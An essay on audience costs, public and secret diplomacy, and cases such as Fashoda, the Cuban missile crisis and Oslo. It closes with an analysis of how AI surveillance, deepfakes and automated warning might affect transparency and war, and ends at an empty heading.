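In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) set out the theory of audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home when they back down from a public threat. In his model, this damage grows as the confrontation goes on. Leaders who expect it will bluff less, so rivals can learn something from their threats. A public threat can also make a leader prefer war to retreat when he would otherwise have avoided war. Fearon expected democracies to be better at making believable threats, because voters can easily remove a leader who disappoints them.

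Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform*, draws on his earlier argument that opposition parties also reveal a government's resolve. An opposition party wants to win office, so it has little reason to help the government bluff. If voters do not want a war, the opposition can gain by saying so, and foreign governments will hear it. If it supports the threat instead, it gives up a chance to criticize the government, which suggests the government could really go to war.

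Suppose that state A threatens war unless state B hands over territory worth 100. If B gives way, it gets nothing. If B resists, it keeps the 100 if A is bluffing, but if A meant the threat, the war leaves B 60 worse off than giving way would have. So B should resist unless it thinks the threat is more than 62.5% likely to be genuine.

Suppose B initially thinks there is a 50% chance that A's threat is genuine. B knows that A's opposition party supports nine in ten genuine threats but only three in ten bluffs. If the opposition supports this threat, B should raise its estimate to 75% and give way; if the opposition objects, B should lower it to 12.5% and resist. A government that expects the opposition to object also has less reason to bluff.

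But a little more information can make war more likely. If the share of genuine threats rises from 50% to 60%, B still does better by resisting, and 60% of threats now end in war instead of 50%. In Schultz's model, the risk of war likewise first grows and then shrinks as audience costs rise from a low level. The risk disappears if B can see exactly how willing A is to fight.

### Schultz's test

Another theory predicts that foreigners will doubt a democracy's threats. Immanuel Kant argued that republics would be cautious about war because the people who suffer in wars have a say in starting them. Political scientists have added that an elected leader risks losing office if a war goes badly. A rival who knows this should suspect a bluff and resist more often. The two theories therefore disagree about how often the targets of democratic threats resist. Neither clearly predicts how many wars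 democracies fight, so Schultz saw that counting wars could not show which theory was right.

He examined 1,654 militarized disputes from 1816 to 1980 and checked whether the target responded to the initiator's first move by threatening, displaying or using force. He then compared disputes started by democracies with the rest, controlling for whether each state was a major power, whether the two shared a border or an alliance, and what the initiator wanted.

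Schultz found that, outside the two world wars, targets were almost 25% less likely to respond militarily when the initiator was a democracy. For a typical dispute over policy between two neighbouring minor powers, the predicted chance of a military response was 34% if the initiator was a democracy and 43% if it was not. Whether the initiator was a major or minor power made about as much difference. The effect did not seem to depend on whether the target was also a democracy. Including disputes from the world wars shrank the effect so much that chance could explain it.

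Democracies might meet less resistance simply because they challenge states that are likely to give way. Schultz tested this by controlling for each target's general tendency to resist. The estimated effect of democracy shrank by 30%, a change he judged small enough to be due to chance. But this method cannot account for democracies that wait to challenge a usually resistant rival until it is temporarily weak.

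### Whether the disputes contained threats

In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) re-examined the datasets that researchers had used to test the theory and found few successful threats by democracies. Many of the disputes involved no coercive threat. For example, a militarized dispute can begin when a patrol boat seizes a foreign fishing vessel. If the fishermen's government does not respond with force, the dispute counts as a challenge that the target did not resist, even if nobody demanded anything.

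Schultz partly addressed this problem by excluding the roughly 27% of his cases in which the initiator had made no demand for change, and he got the same result. But a state can want something without threatening war over it, and a target that does not respond with force has not necessarily given way.

Downes and Sechser therefore used a dataset of real coercive threats, *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011). It covers cases in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour and threatened force if it refused. In these cases, democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states. This is a more direct test of the theory than Schultz's, because it measures whether the target did what the threatening state wanted.

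The test is also small, with only 210 threats. If, say, 50 of them came from democracies and 40% of all threats succeed, luck alone would often produce a gap of about eight percentage points between democracies and other states, in either direction. The test could easily miss a real advantage as large as the nine points in Schultz's example, so the result is good evidence against a large democratic advantage but not against a modest one.

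A threat can fail even when the target believes it. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, point out that the target must also believe the threatening state will hold back if its demand is met. If the target expects to be attacked anyway or to face a bigger demand later, the threatening state gains little by proving its resolve. Elections could make this worse, since a new government may not keep its predecessor's promises.

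### Looking for audience costs in real crises

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) searched crises since 1945 for signs that audience costs had mattered, and found hardly any. They looked most closely at the Suez crisis, the 1962 war between China and India, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis.

One reason is that leaders rarely make threats they cannot back out of. Snyder and Borghard cite a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found no case where a threat committed a leader who was not already committed. Leaders usually leave the time, place and form of their response vague. If they later want to retreat, they can say that the other side did not do quite what they had warned against, or take a minor step, such as boycotting an Olympics, and call that their response.

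Voters also seem to care more about the policy than about whether a leader kept his word. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few cases where audience costs played a minor part, the public had wanted a hard line from the beginning. Such voters might have punished a weak response even if the leader had made no threat.

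The Cuban missile crisis shows how hard it is to isolate the effect. In September 1962 Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. On 16 October, after learning they were there, he told his advisers that he should have said he didn't care, because doing nothing after such a warning would increase the danger. He clearly felt bound by his words, as the theory predicts. But he seems to have been thinking mainly of Moscow's reaction rather than that of American voters. The warning also hadn't stopped Khrushchev, who had already decided in May to send the missiles.

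The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012. He studied about a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs had decided any of them. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, replied that Trachtenberg was partly criticising a claim that is not in the theory, which does not specify which kinds of government can generate audience costs. This is a fair description of the mathematics, which covers only what follows if a leader faces such costs. But Fearon gave democracies as his example of states with strong domestic audiences, and without that link the theory has little bearing on whether openness makes threats believable.

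Defenders of the theory can also argue that audience costs should be hard to see, because leaders who fear them will avoid making threats they might have to abandon. Schultz suggested looking for crises in which leaders had anticipated the costs. Snyder and Borghard did so, and concluded that leaders avoided reckless bluffs mostly because such bluffs were bad policy. Private records may understate the fear of voters, though, since few leaders like to admit that they risked a war to protect their popularity.

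### What survey experiments can show

Researchers can test part of the theory with survey experiments. In a 2007 study, the political scientist Michael Tomz asked Americans to imagine that one country had invaded another. Some read that the president had stayed out, and others read that he had threatened to send troops and then stayed out. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher in the second group. The invasion ended the same way in both stories, so the broken threat explains the difference.

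Trager and Vavreck note in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz also tested two ways audience costs might grow. Participants punished the president more for backing down if fighting had begun, but a display of force alone did not increase the punishment. If real voters behave the same way, a leader cannot easily raise his audience costs to impress a rival without starting to fight.

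Trager and Vavreck's own experiment compared backing down with fighting and winning, and with fighting and losing, which is closer to the choice a leader faces. If losing a war would hurt a leader more at home than backing down, a rival who expects to win still has reason to think the leader will back down.

Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger found in 2016 that Tomz's comparison had combined two kinds of disapproval. Some participants disapproved of the president for breaking his promise, and others for threatening force at all. The second group would also disapprove if he carried out the threat, so their disapproval doesn't make it more believable.

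In *Why So Secretive*, Myrick (2020) used three survey experiments to test whether Americans object to secret operations abroad. Participants slightly preferred openness but cared much more about whether the operation succeeded. The experiments didn't test reactions to broken threats, but the results fit Snyder and Borghard's view that voters mostly judge outcomes.

An experiment avoids the selection effect that makes real crises hard to interpret, because researchers assign the stories at random. It can show that people dislike empty threats when everything else is equal. But participants read a short, neutral description of a retreat, while real voters hear the president defend it and his opponents attack it. Voters may also have forgotten the retreat by the next election.

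An American survey also does not test whether a foreign leader would notice the risk to the president. Snyder and Borghard argue that authoritarian leaders do not understand democratic politics in the way the theory requires. If so, a dictator might mistake a real threat for a bluff even if voters severely punished every broken threat.

### What a free press adds

Schultz also describes Eric Siegel's argument that a free press can prevent uncertainty by reporting a country's military strength, its government's aims and the extent of opposition at home. Seung-Whan Choi and Patrick James found in 2007 that states with open media got into fewer militarized disputes with each other.

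The effect of a free press is hard to separate from the effects of the rest of democracy. Schultz cites a comparison for 1950 to 1992 in which measures of press freedom and democracy agreed in 86% of cases, where each case is one country in one year. Any separate effect of the press therefore has to show up in the remaining 14%. A free press also helps voters hold leaders responsible for wars, so it could affect disputes by making leaders cautious rather than by informing foreigners.

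Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, estimated the size of each country's audience costs without assuming that democracies have higher ones. The costs varied with press freedom, the rules for appointing or removing leaders, and a history of rivalry. Higher audience costs made a country more willing to start disputes, because its opponents expected it to stand firm, but also made other countries less willing to challenge it. Overall, the estimates implied that higher audience costs would make the world more peaceful. However, they assume that leaders respond to audience costs, so they will not persuade anyone who doubts this.

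### Fashoda, read two ways

In July 1898 a French officer, Jean-Baptiste Marchand, raised his country's flag over a ruined fort at Fashoda, on the upper Nile in what is now South Sudan. He had crossed Africa with a little over a hundred soldiers to challenge British control of the river. On 19 September Sir Herbert Kitchener, who had just conquered northern Sudan, arrived with gunboats and a much larger force. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, insisted that Marchand leave, and in early November the French government agreed to withdraw him.

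Schultz cites the crisis in his 2001 book, *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy*, as a case of an opposition party making a threat believable. On 10 October Salisbury's Conservative government published its correspondence with France. Two days later Lord Rosebery, a former Liberal prime minister, endorsed the government's policy and said that a government that retreated would not last a week. This was a clear public statement of audience costs from a politician who could have gained from attacking Salisbury. The French, by contrast, were bitterly divided over the Dreyfus affair, in which the army had convicted a Jewish officer of treason on false evidence. Their cabinet fell on 25 October.

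Paris may have learned less from the Liberals' support than it seems, because the policy had been theirs. In March 1895 Sir Edward Grey, then a junior minister in Rosebery's Liberal government, warned the House of Commons that Britain would regard a French expedition to the Nile as unfriendly. The Liberals could hardly oppose the same position three years later. France had also sent Marchand despite Grey's warning, so a public commitment had not been enough to deter the expedition.

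The timing fits Schultz's account but also fits a simpler one based on military strength. By about the end of September, the British ambassador had privately told the French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, that refusing to withdraw could lead to a break with Britain. In late October the British navy, far stronger than the French, prepared for war. Russia, France's ally, offered no useful help. Delcassé wrote to his wife that France had only arguments while the British had troops. British unity probably ended any hope that Salisbury would soften, but it would have mattered much less if France could have won a war.

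Finel and Lord think openness did more harm than good at Fashoda. According to The Wilson Quarterly, they found that newspapers in both countries regularly printed unauthorised views and gave more attention to belligerent statements than to conciliatory ones. In their account, the leaders avoided war because they shielded themselves from this pressure and kept talking in secret. They argue that without transparency, the crisis might never have happened, or might have ended sooner and less bitterly.

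The evidence for this argument is strongest on how the crisis ended. Delcassé asked the British ambassador not to drive him into a corner, and hoped for a concession that would let France withdraw with dignity. After Salisbury had published the correspondence, British voters could have seen even a small concession as a retreat. The political danger that Rosebery described therefore made the British threat more believable and a compromise harder.

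Openness is much less likely to have created the crisis. French ministers and officials had planned the expedition with little public debate, and Marchand had no telegraph line to Paris. His government depended on British messages for early news of his position, including a report from Kitchener that exaggerated how short of supplies he was. The two governments also had a real conflict of interest over the Nile, which more restrained newspapers would not have removed.

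Schultz's account and Finel and Lord's are partly compatible. British unity helps explain why France gave way, and the publicity helps explain why France got so little in return. In March 1899 Britain and France agreed on a boundary that kept France out of the Nile valley.

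## Secret talks and open diplomacy

Britain and France ended the Fashoda crisis largely through private talks, but twenty years later many people blamed secret diplomacy for the First World War. In November 1917 the Bolsheviks, who had just seized power in Russia, began publishing the tsar's secret treaties, in which the Allies had promised one another territory they hoped to win. On 8 January 1918 President Woodrow Wilson called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at" in the first of his Fourteen Points, a list of American peace terms.

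Those treaties could not have caused the war, because the Allies signed them after it began. Governments knew about the main pre-war alliances, though not all of their terms. The great uncertainty in July 1914 was whether Britain would fight, and Britain had no alliance with France or Russia to publish.

In March 1918 Wilson narrowed his demand, telling his secretary of state that he objected to secret agreements, not to private discussion of delicate matters. At the Paris peace conference the next year, he and the British, French and Italian leaders settled the hardest questions in private. Reporters could attend the full sessions, which mostly approved what the leaders had already decided. The League of Nations, which the conference created, required its members to publish their treaties but not to negotiate them in public.

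Wilson later treated secret agreements and secret negotiations as separate problems. A secret agreement hides what states have promised each other, so a rival may misjudge their strength. If the agreement is published, negotiating it in secret may hide only how the states reached it.

### Hidden allies

A secret ally can rule out a deal, as the stolen defence plans did in the example of the disputed territory. State A, which has the ally, rates its chances of winning higher and demands more, but state B does not know about the ally and so sees no reason to offer more.

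Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub tested this idea in a second article of 2016, *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict*. They used records of once-secret alliances to identify states that were stronger than their opponents could have known. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, they concluded that bargaining fails when a state's secret capabilities exceed what its opponent expects, and that the resulting mutual optimism is a significant cause of conflict. This is a more direct test than studies that use an even balance of power as a sign of uncertainty, because only one side knows about a secret alliance.

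The finding has two weaknesses. States that expect a war have more reason to look for secret allies, so the danger of war may have caused some of the alliances. Researchers also can't study secret alliances that never came to light. War and revolution can expose them, as in Russia in 1917, so alliances that stayed hidden through a long peace are more likely to be missing from the data.

A rival that learns of a secret alliance in time may back down instead, as Tsar Alexander did over Saxony in 1815.

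### Why a private threat can work

The theory of audience costs implies that leaders should make their threats in public, because they can drop a private threat without losing support at home. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, adds that the leader receiving the threat also has a domestic audience, and can give way to a private threat more easily because that audience may never learn of it. In his model, a private threat can be just as effective as a public one, even though it is less believable.

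The earlier example of a threat over territory worth 100 shows why. State B should yield if it thinks the threat is more than 62.5% likely to be genuine. Suppose yielding in public would also humiliate B's leader, a further loss of 40. The threshold then rises to 87.5%. B will therefore yield to a private threat that it considers 70% likely to be genuine but resist a public one that it considers 80% likely to be genuine, which will probably lead to war.

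Kurizaki's historical case is the dispute over the boundary between Alaska and Canada, whose foreign relations Britain still controlled. In 1903 the two governments referred it to a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and the British lord chief justice. President Theodore Roosevelt privately let British ministers know that he would take the land if the tribunal failed to agree. The Theodore Roosevelt Center's *Alaska Border Dispute* cites a letter in which Roosevelt told his secretary of state, John Hay, that he was willing to go to war. That October the British judge sided with the Americans, who won most of what they wanted.

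The British government could present this defeat as the decision of a court. Canadians were furious anyway, and the two Canadian members refused to sign. It is hard to tell how much the threat mattered, because the Americans also had a strong legal case.

A private threat also has to reach a leader who might yield. Burns's private warning to Putin in November 2021 made no difference.

Katagiri and Min looked for broader evidence in more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, using statistical methods to compare Soviet statements with the White House's assessments of Soviet resolve. Private statements affected those assessments more than public ones did, apparently because public statements contained more noise. Military and other material actions affected the assessments most. The study covers only one crisis and only the White House's view of it, but it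 is evidence against the idea that governments ignore what a rival tells them in private.

### Bargaining in front of voters

Openness can also change what negotiators ask for. Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, used a game-theoretic model to compare public and private talks. Voters often do not know whether their representative is defending their interests. In public talks, a representative can reassure them by taking a hard line, even when a compromise would serve voters better, and this makes the talks more likely to fail.

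Negotiators may also posture to protect their professional reputations. In *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, Fingleton and Raith model negotiators who differ in how well they can judge what the other side will accept. When employers see every offer, a poor negotiator bargains more aggressively to look as though he knows the other side will give in. He has less opportunity to pretend when they see only the final deal.

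Openness is more useful in another model, from *Open- versus closed-door negotiations*, where voters can end the talks if they dislike how an offer was received. The other side then risks losing the deal altogether if it rejects an offer, so it becomes less likely to reject one. This lets the negotiator whose voters are watching safely ask for more. The two models' results differ partly because voters have different powers in each, so neither result applies to every negotiation.

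Negotiators can often avoid an audience by moving to another room. *Negotiating with your mouth full* argues that this happens in the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, using data on informal breaks in its meetings from 1990 to 2019. As formal sessions become more open, negotiators have more reason to discuss sensitive subjects elsewhere. In Paris, Wilson and his colleagues similarly moved sensitive discussions out of the formal sessions.

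Private talks can help the states taking part at the expense of others. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of disputes at the World Trade Organization, notes evidence that governments settle more often in private, but argues that privacy also lets them make deals that disadvantage other countries. Trade disputes are very different from wars, though Canadians may have faced a similar problem in 1903.

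### The missiles in Turkey

The settlement of the Cuban missile crisis had a public part and a secret one. On 26 October 1962 Khrushchev offered in a private letter to remove his missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade the island. The next morning Moscow radio broadcast a second letter, which also demanded that the Americans remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. There were only fifteen launchers, and Kennedy thought they had little military use. But they were part of NATO's defences, and he feared that trading them under pressure would make the allies doubt American promises.

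That evening Kennedy met about eight of his advisers in the Oval Office. They agreed that his brother Robert, the attorney general, should speak to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the Americans needed the Soviets to commit by the next day to removing their missiles from Cuba. He also said that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within four or five months, but that the promise could not be part of any public agreement. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he was withdrawing his missiles. The last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963.

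Kennedy did not tell the Turkish government, most of NATO or even the rest of the committee that advised him during the crisis, including his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, about the deal. Khrushchev did not consult Fidel Castro before announcing the withdrawal. Castro then refused to let inspectors into Cuba. Inspections had been a condition of the American pledge not to invade, so the pledge never became a formal agreement, though the United States has not invaded since.

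How much the secret promise contributed is uncertain. Soviet records suggest that when Dobrynin's report of the offer arrived, Khrushchev had already told his colleagues they would have to retreat. If so, the public pledge and the danger of war may have been enough, and the promise about Turkey made the decision easier to accept. Secrecy may not have been essential either. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had prepared a way for the United Nations to propose the trade publicly if Khrushchev refused. Kennedy might therefore have accepted an open trade rather than fight, even though it would have done him more political harm.

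The secrecy made the outcome look like a simple victory for American firmness. In December 1962 a magazine article that Kennedy had seen in draft accused Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, of having "wanted a Munich" because he had suggested trading bases. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's posthumous 1969 memoir, admitted in 1989 that he had changed the text to hide the deal.

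The former American official Leslie Gelb argued in 2012 that later leaders learned from this false history to distrust compromise. It probably influenced journalists, voters and politicians who knew only the public version, possibly including Johnson. But it cannot explain every hardline decision that followed, because Rusk, Robert McNamara and McGeorge Bundy all knew about the Turkish promise and within three years were supporting a larger war in Vietnam.

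### Giving an enemy a secret to keep

Khrushchev had to trust a promise that Kennedy would have denied making. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, explains why such a promise can be believable. A leader who secretly reassures an enemy despite strong opposition at home risks political damage if the enemy reveals what he said. A leader who meant to break his word would be less willing to take that risk.

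Her first case is President Nixon's visit to China in 1972. Nixon privately made promises about Taiwan that he was unwilling to make in public, including that he would not support its independence. Many conservatives in his own party supported Taiwan's government, so the Chinese could have embarrassed him by publishing his assurances.

On 29 October 1962 Dobrynin brought Robert Kennedy a letter from Khrushchev that put in writing the promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy returned it the next day, explaining that such a document could one day damage his political career. His refusal kept written proof out of the exchange, but Moscow could still have announced what he had said.

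Secret talks do get exposed, but exposure doesn't always help make peace. In 1917 Emperor Karl of Austria-Hungary wrote in a secret letter that he would support French claims to Alsace-Lorraine, which belonged to his ally Germany. The talks failed, and in April 1918 the French prime minister published the letter. Karl then had to reassure the Germans by tying his country more closely to them, which made a separate peace less likely.

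Exposure may also hurt a leader less if the policy works, as Myrick's experiments on covert operations suggest. If voters judge secret talks the same way, the leader is most vulnerable while the talks are unfinished. But voters may object more to a concession to an enemy than to the secrecy, and her experiments did not test this.

*Costly Concealment* (2022) offers another reason to take friendly words seriously. It argues that a state puts itself at a disadvantage when it keeps up a cooperative appearance while secretly planning something hostile. Hiding his plan probably hurt Putin in 2022, because he lost the chance to hear objections from officials such as Kozak early enough to change it.

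### Oslo and the people outside the room

Yarhi-Milo's other case is the 1993 negotiation in Norway between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). The PLO was not a state, so an agreement with it could not by itself prevent a war between states. But Jordan signed a peace treaty with Israel the following year, which would have been harder without a Palestinian agreement.

By January 1993, Israel was already holding official talks in Washington with Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. According to Israel State Archives, those talks stalled over the size and powers of a Palestinian council, and made no real progress without open support from the PLO. That month, two Israeli academics, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak, began unofficial talks with a senior PLO official, Ahmed Qurei. Israeli officials joined them in May. According to a summary of the book *Making Peace with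 the PLO*, Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin knew about these unofficial talks almost from the start, while American officials missed many signs of them.

The two sets of talks took place at about the same time and dealt with the same conflict, but only the secret ones produced an agreement. This suggests that secrecy helped, though it was not the only difference. In Norway, Israel spoke directly to the organisation whose approval it needed. Secrecy probably mattered because it let Rabin negotiate with that organisation before he had to defend doing so to voters.

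The Israeli cabinet debated the agreement for five and a half hours on 30 August and approved it by 16 votes to none, with two abstentions. *An Inside Look at Rabin's Oslo Expectations* (Makovsky, 2023) describes the newly released transcript. Rabin had kept the army's leaders out because he thought it wrong to involve them in a political decision. Ehud Barak, the chief of staff, had first seen the text shortly before the meeting. He asked how Israeli settlers would travel safely on roads through areas under Palestinian control.

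The intelligence agencies had also been left out, and Makovsky thinks this led to a serious mistake. Ministers discussed whether the PLO would be strong enough to suppress its rival Hamas, but hardly considered whether it would want to. They did foresee some of the danger. Ben-Ami, commenting on the same records for Project Syndicate, quotes the foreign minister, Shimon Peres, warning that the PLO could "fall apart" and that an "Iran-like Hamas" might replace it.

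Opponents of the deal had little time to get used to it, because the two sides signed it at the White House on 13 September, two weeks after the cabinet vote. Ministers correctly expected a fierce reaction from settlers and their supporters, and planned a public campaign to answer it. Hamas and other Palestinian groups also rejected the agreement. Violence by opponents on both sides followed, and in November 1995 an Israeli extremist assassinated Rabin.

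More open talks might have given the government time to build support and let its security officials find weaknesses in the plan. Openness would also have given opponents months to stop it. Many would have opposed the plan however they learned of it, because they objected to giving up land or to recognising Israel. Rabin might have found some of those weaknesses without much publicity by telling a few intelligence officers about the talks, at some risk of a leak.

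### The secret talks that nobody remembers

The best-known secret talks are mostly successful ones, because negotiators who reach an agreement write memoirs about it, while those who fail often have good reasons to stay silent. Judging secret diplomacy by Cuba, China and Oslo therefore makes it look more effective than it is. Such talks can also easily disappear from the record. Israel State Archives found no account of the Oslo talks in the government's files and relied on papers that Hirschfeld donated, which he might have had no reason to keep if the talks had failed.

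An opposite bias can make secret talks look less effective than they are. Yarhi-Milo expects leaders to offer secret reassurance when they face strong opposition at home, which is also when an agreement is hardest to reach or keep. Secret talks could then fail more often than open ones even if secrecy improved their chances.

For a fair comparison, researchers would list disputes without regard to how they ended and search both sides' archives for private contacts in each. They would then compare disputes with similar stakes, balances of power and levels of domestic opposition. They would have to count abandoned contacts as well as completed deals, and record whether the deals lasted and whom they harmed among those excluded from the talks.

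Accidental leaks could provide a sharper test. If a reporter recognised a negotiator at an airport, for example, researchers could compare the exposed talks with similar ones that stayed secret. They would have to exclude deliberate leaks, because people who leak to wreck a negotiation are likely to choose one that is close to success.

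## What the record implies for transparency supplied by AI

Governments already use artificial intelligence (AI) to search satellite photographs and translate foreign messages. When one state uses AI to watch another, the history of spies, satellites and inspectors applies fairly directly, because both sides are still states. It is less clear whether that history applies to AI developers, or to AI systems that might one day hold power. AI surveillance is too new for anyone to have tested its effect on war, so conclusions about that effect are mostly inferred from older cases.

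### What AI makes easier

AI helps most with the routine part of interpretation, finding the few pictures or messages that need an expert's attention. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, used software to pick out objects in drone video. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a hypothetical system for a submarine. A camera on the mast scans the horizon, and the software draws a box around each vessel, labels it and shows its confidence in the label. If confidence is low, the officer on watch sees a warning requesting help.

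Image-analysis software could have helped the Americans settle whether there was a missile gap once they had enough photographs, because a computer can search thousands of pictures for hidden launchers without fatigue. But in 1960 the analysts were mainly short of photographs, and software cannot search a region that no camera has covered.

Faster translation might have helped in 1941. On Saturday 6 December, a US Navy translator, Dorothy Edgers, roughly translated a message from the Japanese consulate in Honolulu that set out light signals for reporting American ship movements. She thought it was important, but her superior left it until Monday, and Japan attacked on Sunday. A machine could have translated the message days earlier, as soon as codebreakers had deciphered it, but someone would still have had to take it seriously.

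AI does much less to reveal resolve, because no software can find a decision that a leader has not yet made. Irajpanah used software to measure how uncertain American intelligence analysts sounded, and a spy agency could do the same with stolen documents. Public speeches would be less useful, since a government that expected a rival to analyze them with software could word them to produce the result it wanted.

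A government might use AI to demonstrate its own resolve. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue that a nuclear threat may be more believable if an automated system would carry it out, because the leader has given up some of the power to back down. They note that the Soviet Union deployed an automated launch system during the Cold War. But Snyder and Borghard found that leaders in a crisis nearly always left themselves a way to back out of their threats, so few may want such a system. The rival would also need proof that nobody could switch the system off, since a bluffing government would also claim that nobody could.

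### What it could have changed in 2022

Making images easier to sort would probably not have convinced Zelenskyy that Russia was about to invade, because the dispute was about Putin's intentions, not the number of troops. Zelenskyy also remained unconvinced by his own border guards' recording of a Chechen commander, and a faster translation would not have made it more persuasive.

Putin's worst mistake was underestimating Ukrainians' willingness to fight, even though a published poll had already contradicted his view. An AI system could have summarised the poll for him, but he had hidden his plan to invade from most of the people who might have used such a summary to argue with him.

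AI might have done more to correct the military forecasts. By tracking fuel lorries and supply dumps across thousands of commercial photographs, it might have shown other governments the shortages that Piotr Krawczyk, the Polish intelligence chief, noticed among Russian troops in Belarus. Washington might then have sent Ukraine more weapons. AI could also have given sceptical allies some evidence they could check for themselves, though not about Putin's intentions.

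Shared software could create a false consensus, however. If five allies each have a 20% chance of wrongly dismissing an attack, and their errors are independent, all five will be wrong about once in 3,000 cases. If they all rely on the same flawed system, all five will be wrong one time in five. Something similar happened in 2022, when Kyiv and Paris treated each other's doubts as confirmation of their own.

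### Fabricated evidence

Governments have long acted on false reports, such as Moscow's claim in 1967 that Israeli brigades were massing near Syria. AI makes it much easier to fake convincing photographs and recordings, which adds to what Wohlstetter called noise. In March 2022 a fake video showed Zelenskyy telling his soldiers to surrender. The video was crude and he quickly denied it, but later systems can produce far better ones.

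Even a fake that fools nobody can do harm, because it gives people a reason to dismiss genuine evidence. Frequent fakes would make a genuine recording less convincing, just as Egypt's frequent military exercises made its troop movements a less reliable warning of attack in 1973.

Fabricated evidence will probably do more harm to disclosure than to secret collection. A government knows where its own satellite pictures came from, but the allies and newspapers that receive them do not. Many Americans thought the Zimmermann telegram was a forgery until Zimmermann admitted it was real. A minister in his position today could claim that AI had produced the telegram, and many people might believe him. Governments can reduce the problem by pointing to photographs from several independent companies, since a forger would have to tamper with all of them.

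AI may also help states hide real weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates a race between technology that helps a state build nuclear weapons and technology that helps others detect the programme. It assumes a 50% chance of detection when the two are evenly matched. The simulations can therefore show what would happen if one technology improved faster, but not which one will.

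### Why it might calm rivals

Early and Gartzke found that serious disputes are rarer when states own reconnaissance satellites. This is the best historical evidence for optimism about transparency supplied by AI, which might extend the benefit to governments that can buy commercial satellite photographs but cannot afford hundreds of analysts. However, the finding comes mostly from rich or well-protected states, so poorer ones might gain less.

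Schub's distinction between justified and unjustified certainty also suggests that AI might make war less likely if its confidence matched its accuracy. A precise but unfounded estimate of victory could make war more likely.

AI might also make inspections safer for the inspected state, if a machine could report violations without revealing anything else. Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty are a simple precedent. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from the outside.

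A camera with built-in AI might do something similar in a factory, by reporting any banned weapon and deleting all its other pictures. The host would need to be sure that the camera had deleted them. After the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq, a promise from the inspectors would not be enough.

### Why it might frighten them

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI could make it much easier to find an enemy's nuclear warheads, missiles and submarines. A state that feared losing them in a surprise attack might keep its forces ready to launch at short notice and take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously. Lord similarly feared that transparency would encourage the strong to attack the weak. In 1961, better knowledge of Soviet forces had already allowed Carl Kaysen to sketch an attack that might destroy most of them on the ground.

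Missiles on lorries are harder to destroy than the fixed launchers of 1961 because they can move after a satellite photographs them. If a launcher can travel at 40 kilometres an hour and analysts take six hours to find it in a photograph, it could be anywhere within 240 kilometres of where it was photographed, an area of about 181,000 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the delay, so if software finds the launcher in 15 minutes, the area shrinks to about 314 square kilometres.

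But a missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, during which the launcher could travel 20 kilometres. The attacker would have to track the launcher continuously, which requires many more satellites or aircraft as well as better software. Submarines are even harder to track, because cameras cannot detect them in deep water. AI can find faint engine noise in sonar recordings, but only if a microphone was close enough to pick it up.

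An attacker would also have to find nearly every weapon. If it had an independent 90% chance of finding each of 50 launchers, it would find them all only about once in 200 attempts. The Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers in mid-1961, and an attacker with the same odds would find all four about two times in three. AI therefore threatens small nuclear forces more than large ones, and a state with a small force might respond by building more missiles. Khrushchev's attempt to put missiles in Cuba is a partial precedent.

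The owner's fear may grow faster than the real danger, because an attacker will not reveal how well its software works and could not easily prove that it works badly.

AI could also give leaders less time to think. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI's recommendations, though he said there were still few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start a war. In 1983 Perroots advised against responding to the Soviet alert, and a system that automatically matched each rise in a rival's readiness would have given him no chance to do so.

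The Soviet RYaN programme, which tracked a long list of warning signs that were also common in peacetime, is the closest precedent for automated warning. A modern system could track thousands more, which would produce even more false alarms if it treated every sign as an alarm. It could also learn how many signs appear in an ordinary fortnight, as RYaN's designers should have done. But it would still have few real surprise attacks to learn from, each by a different attacker.

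Finally, AI could uncover hostile plans that really exist. A better translation of the Zimmermann telegram would not have made it less alarming, because the plan it described was real. AI translation would also be limited by which letters a spy could steal. Germany learned from Siebert's letters about Britain's naval talks with Russia but not about the planned British visit to Germany. Software that translated every stolen letter would reduce such gaps only if the spy had access to letters on both subjects.

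### The US–China channel

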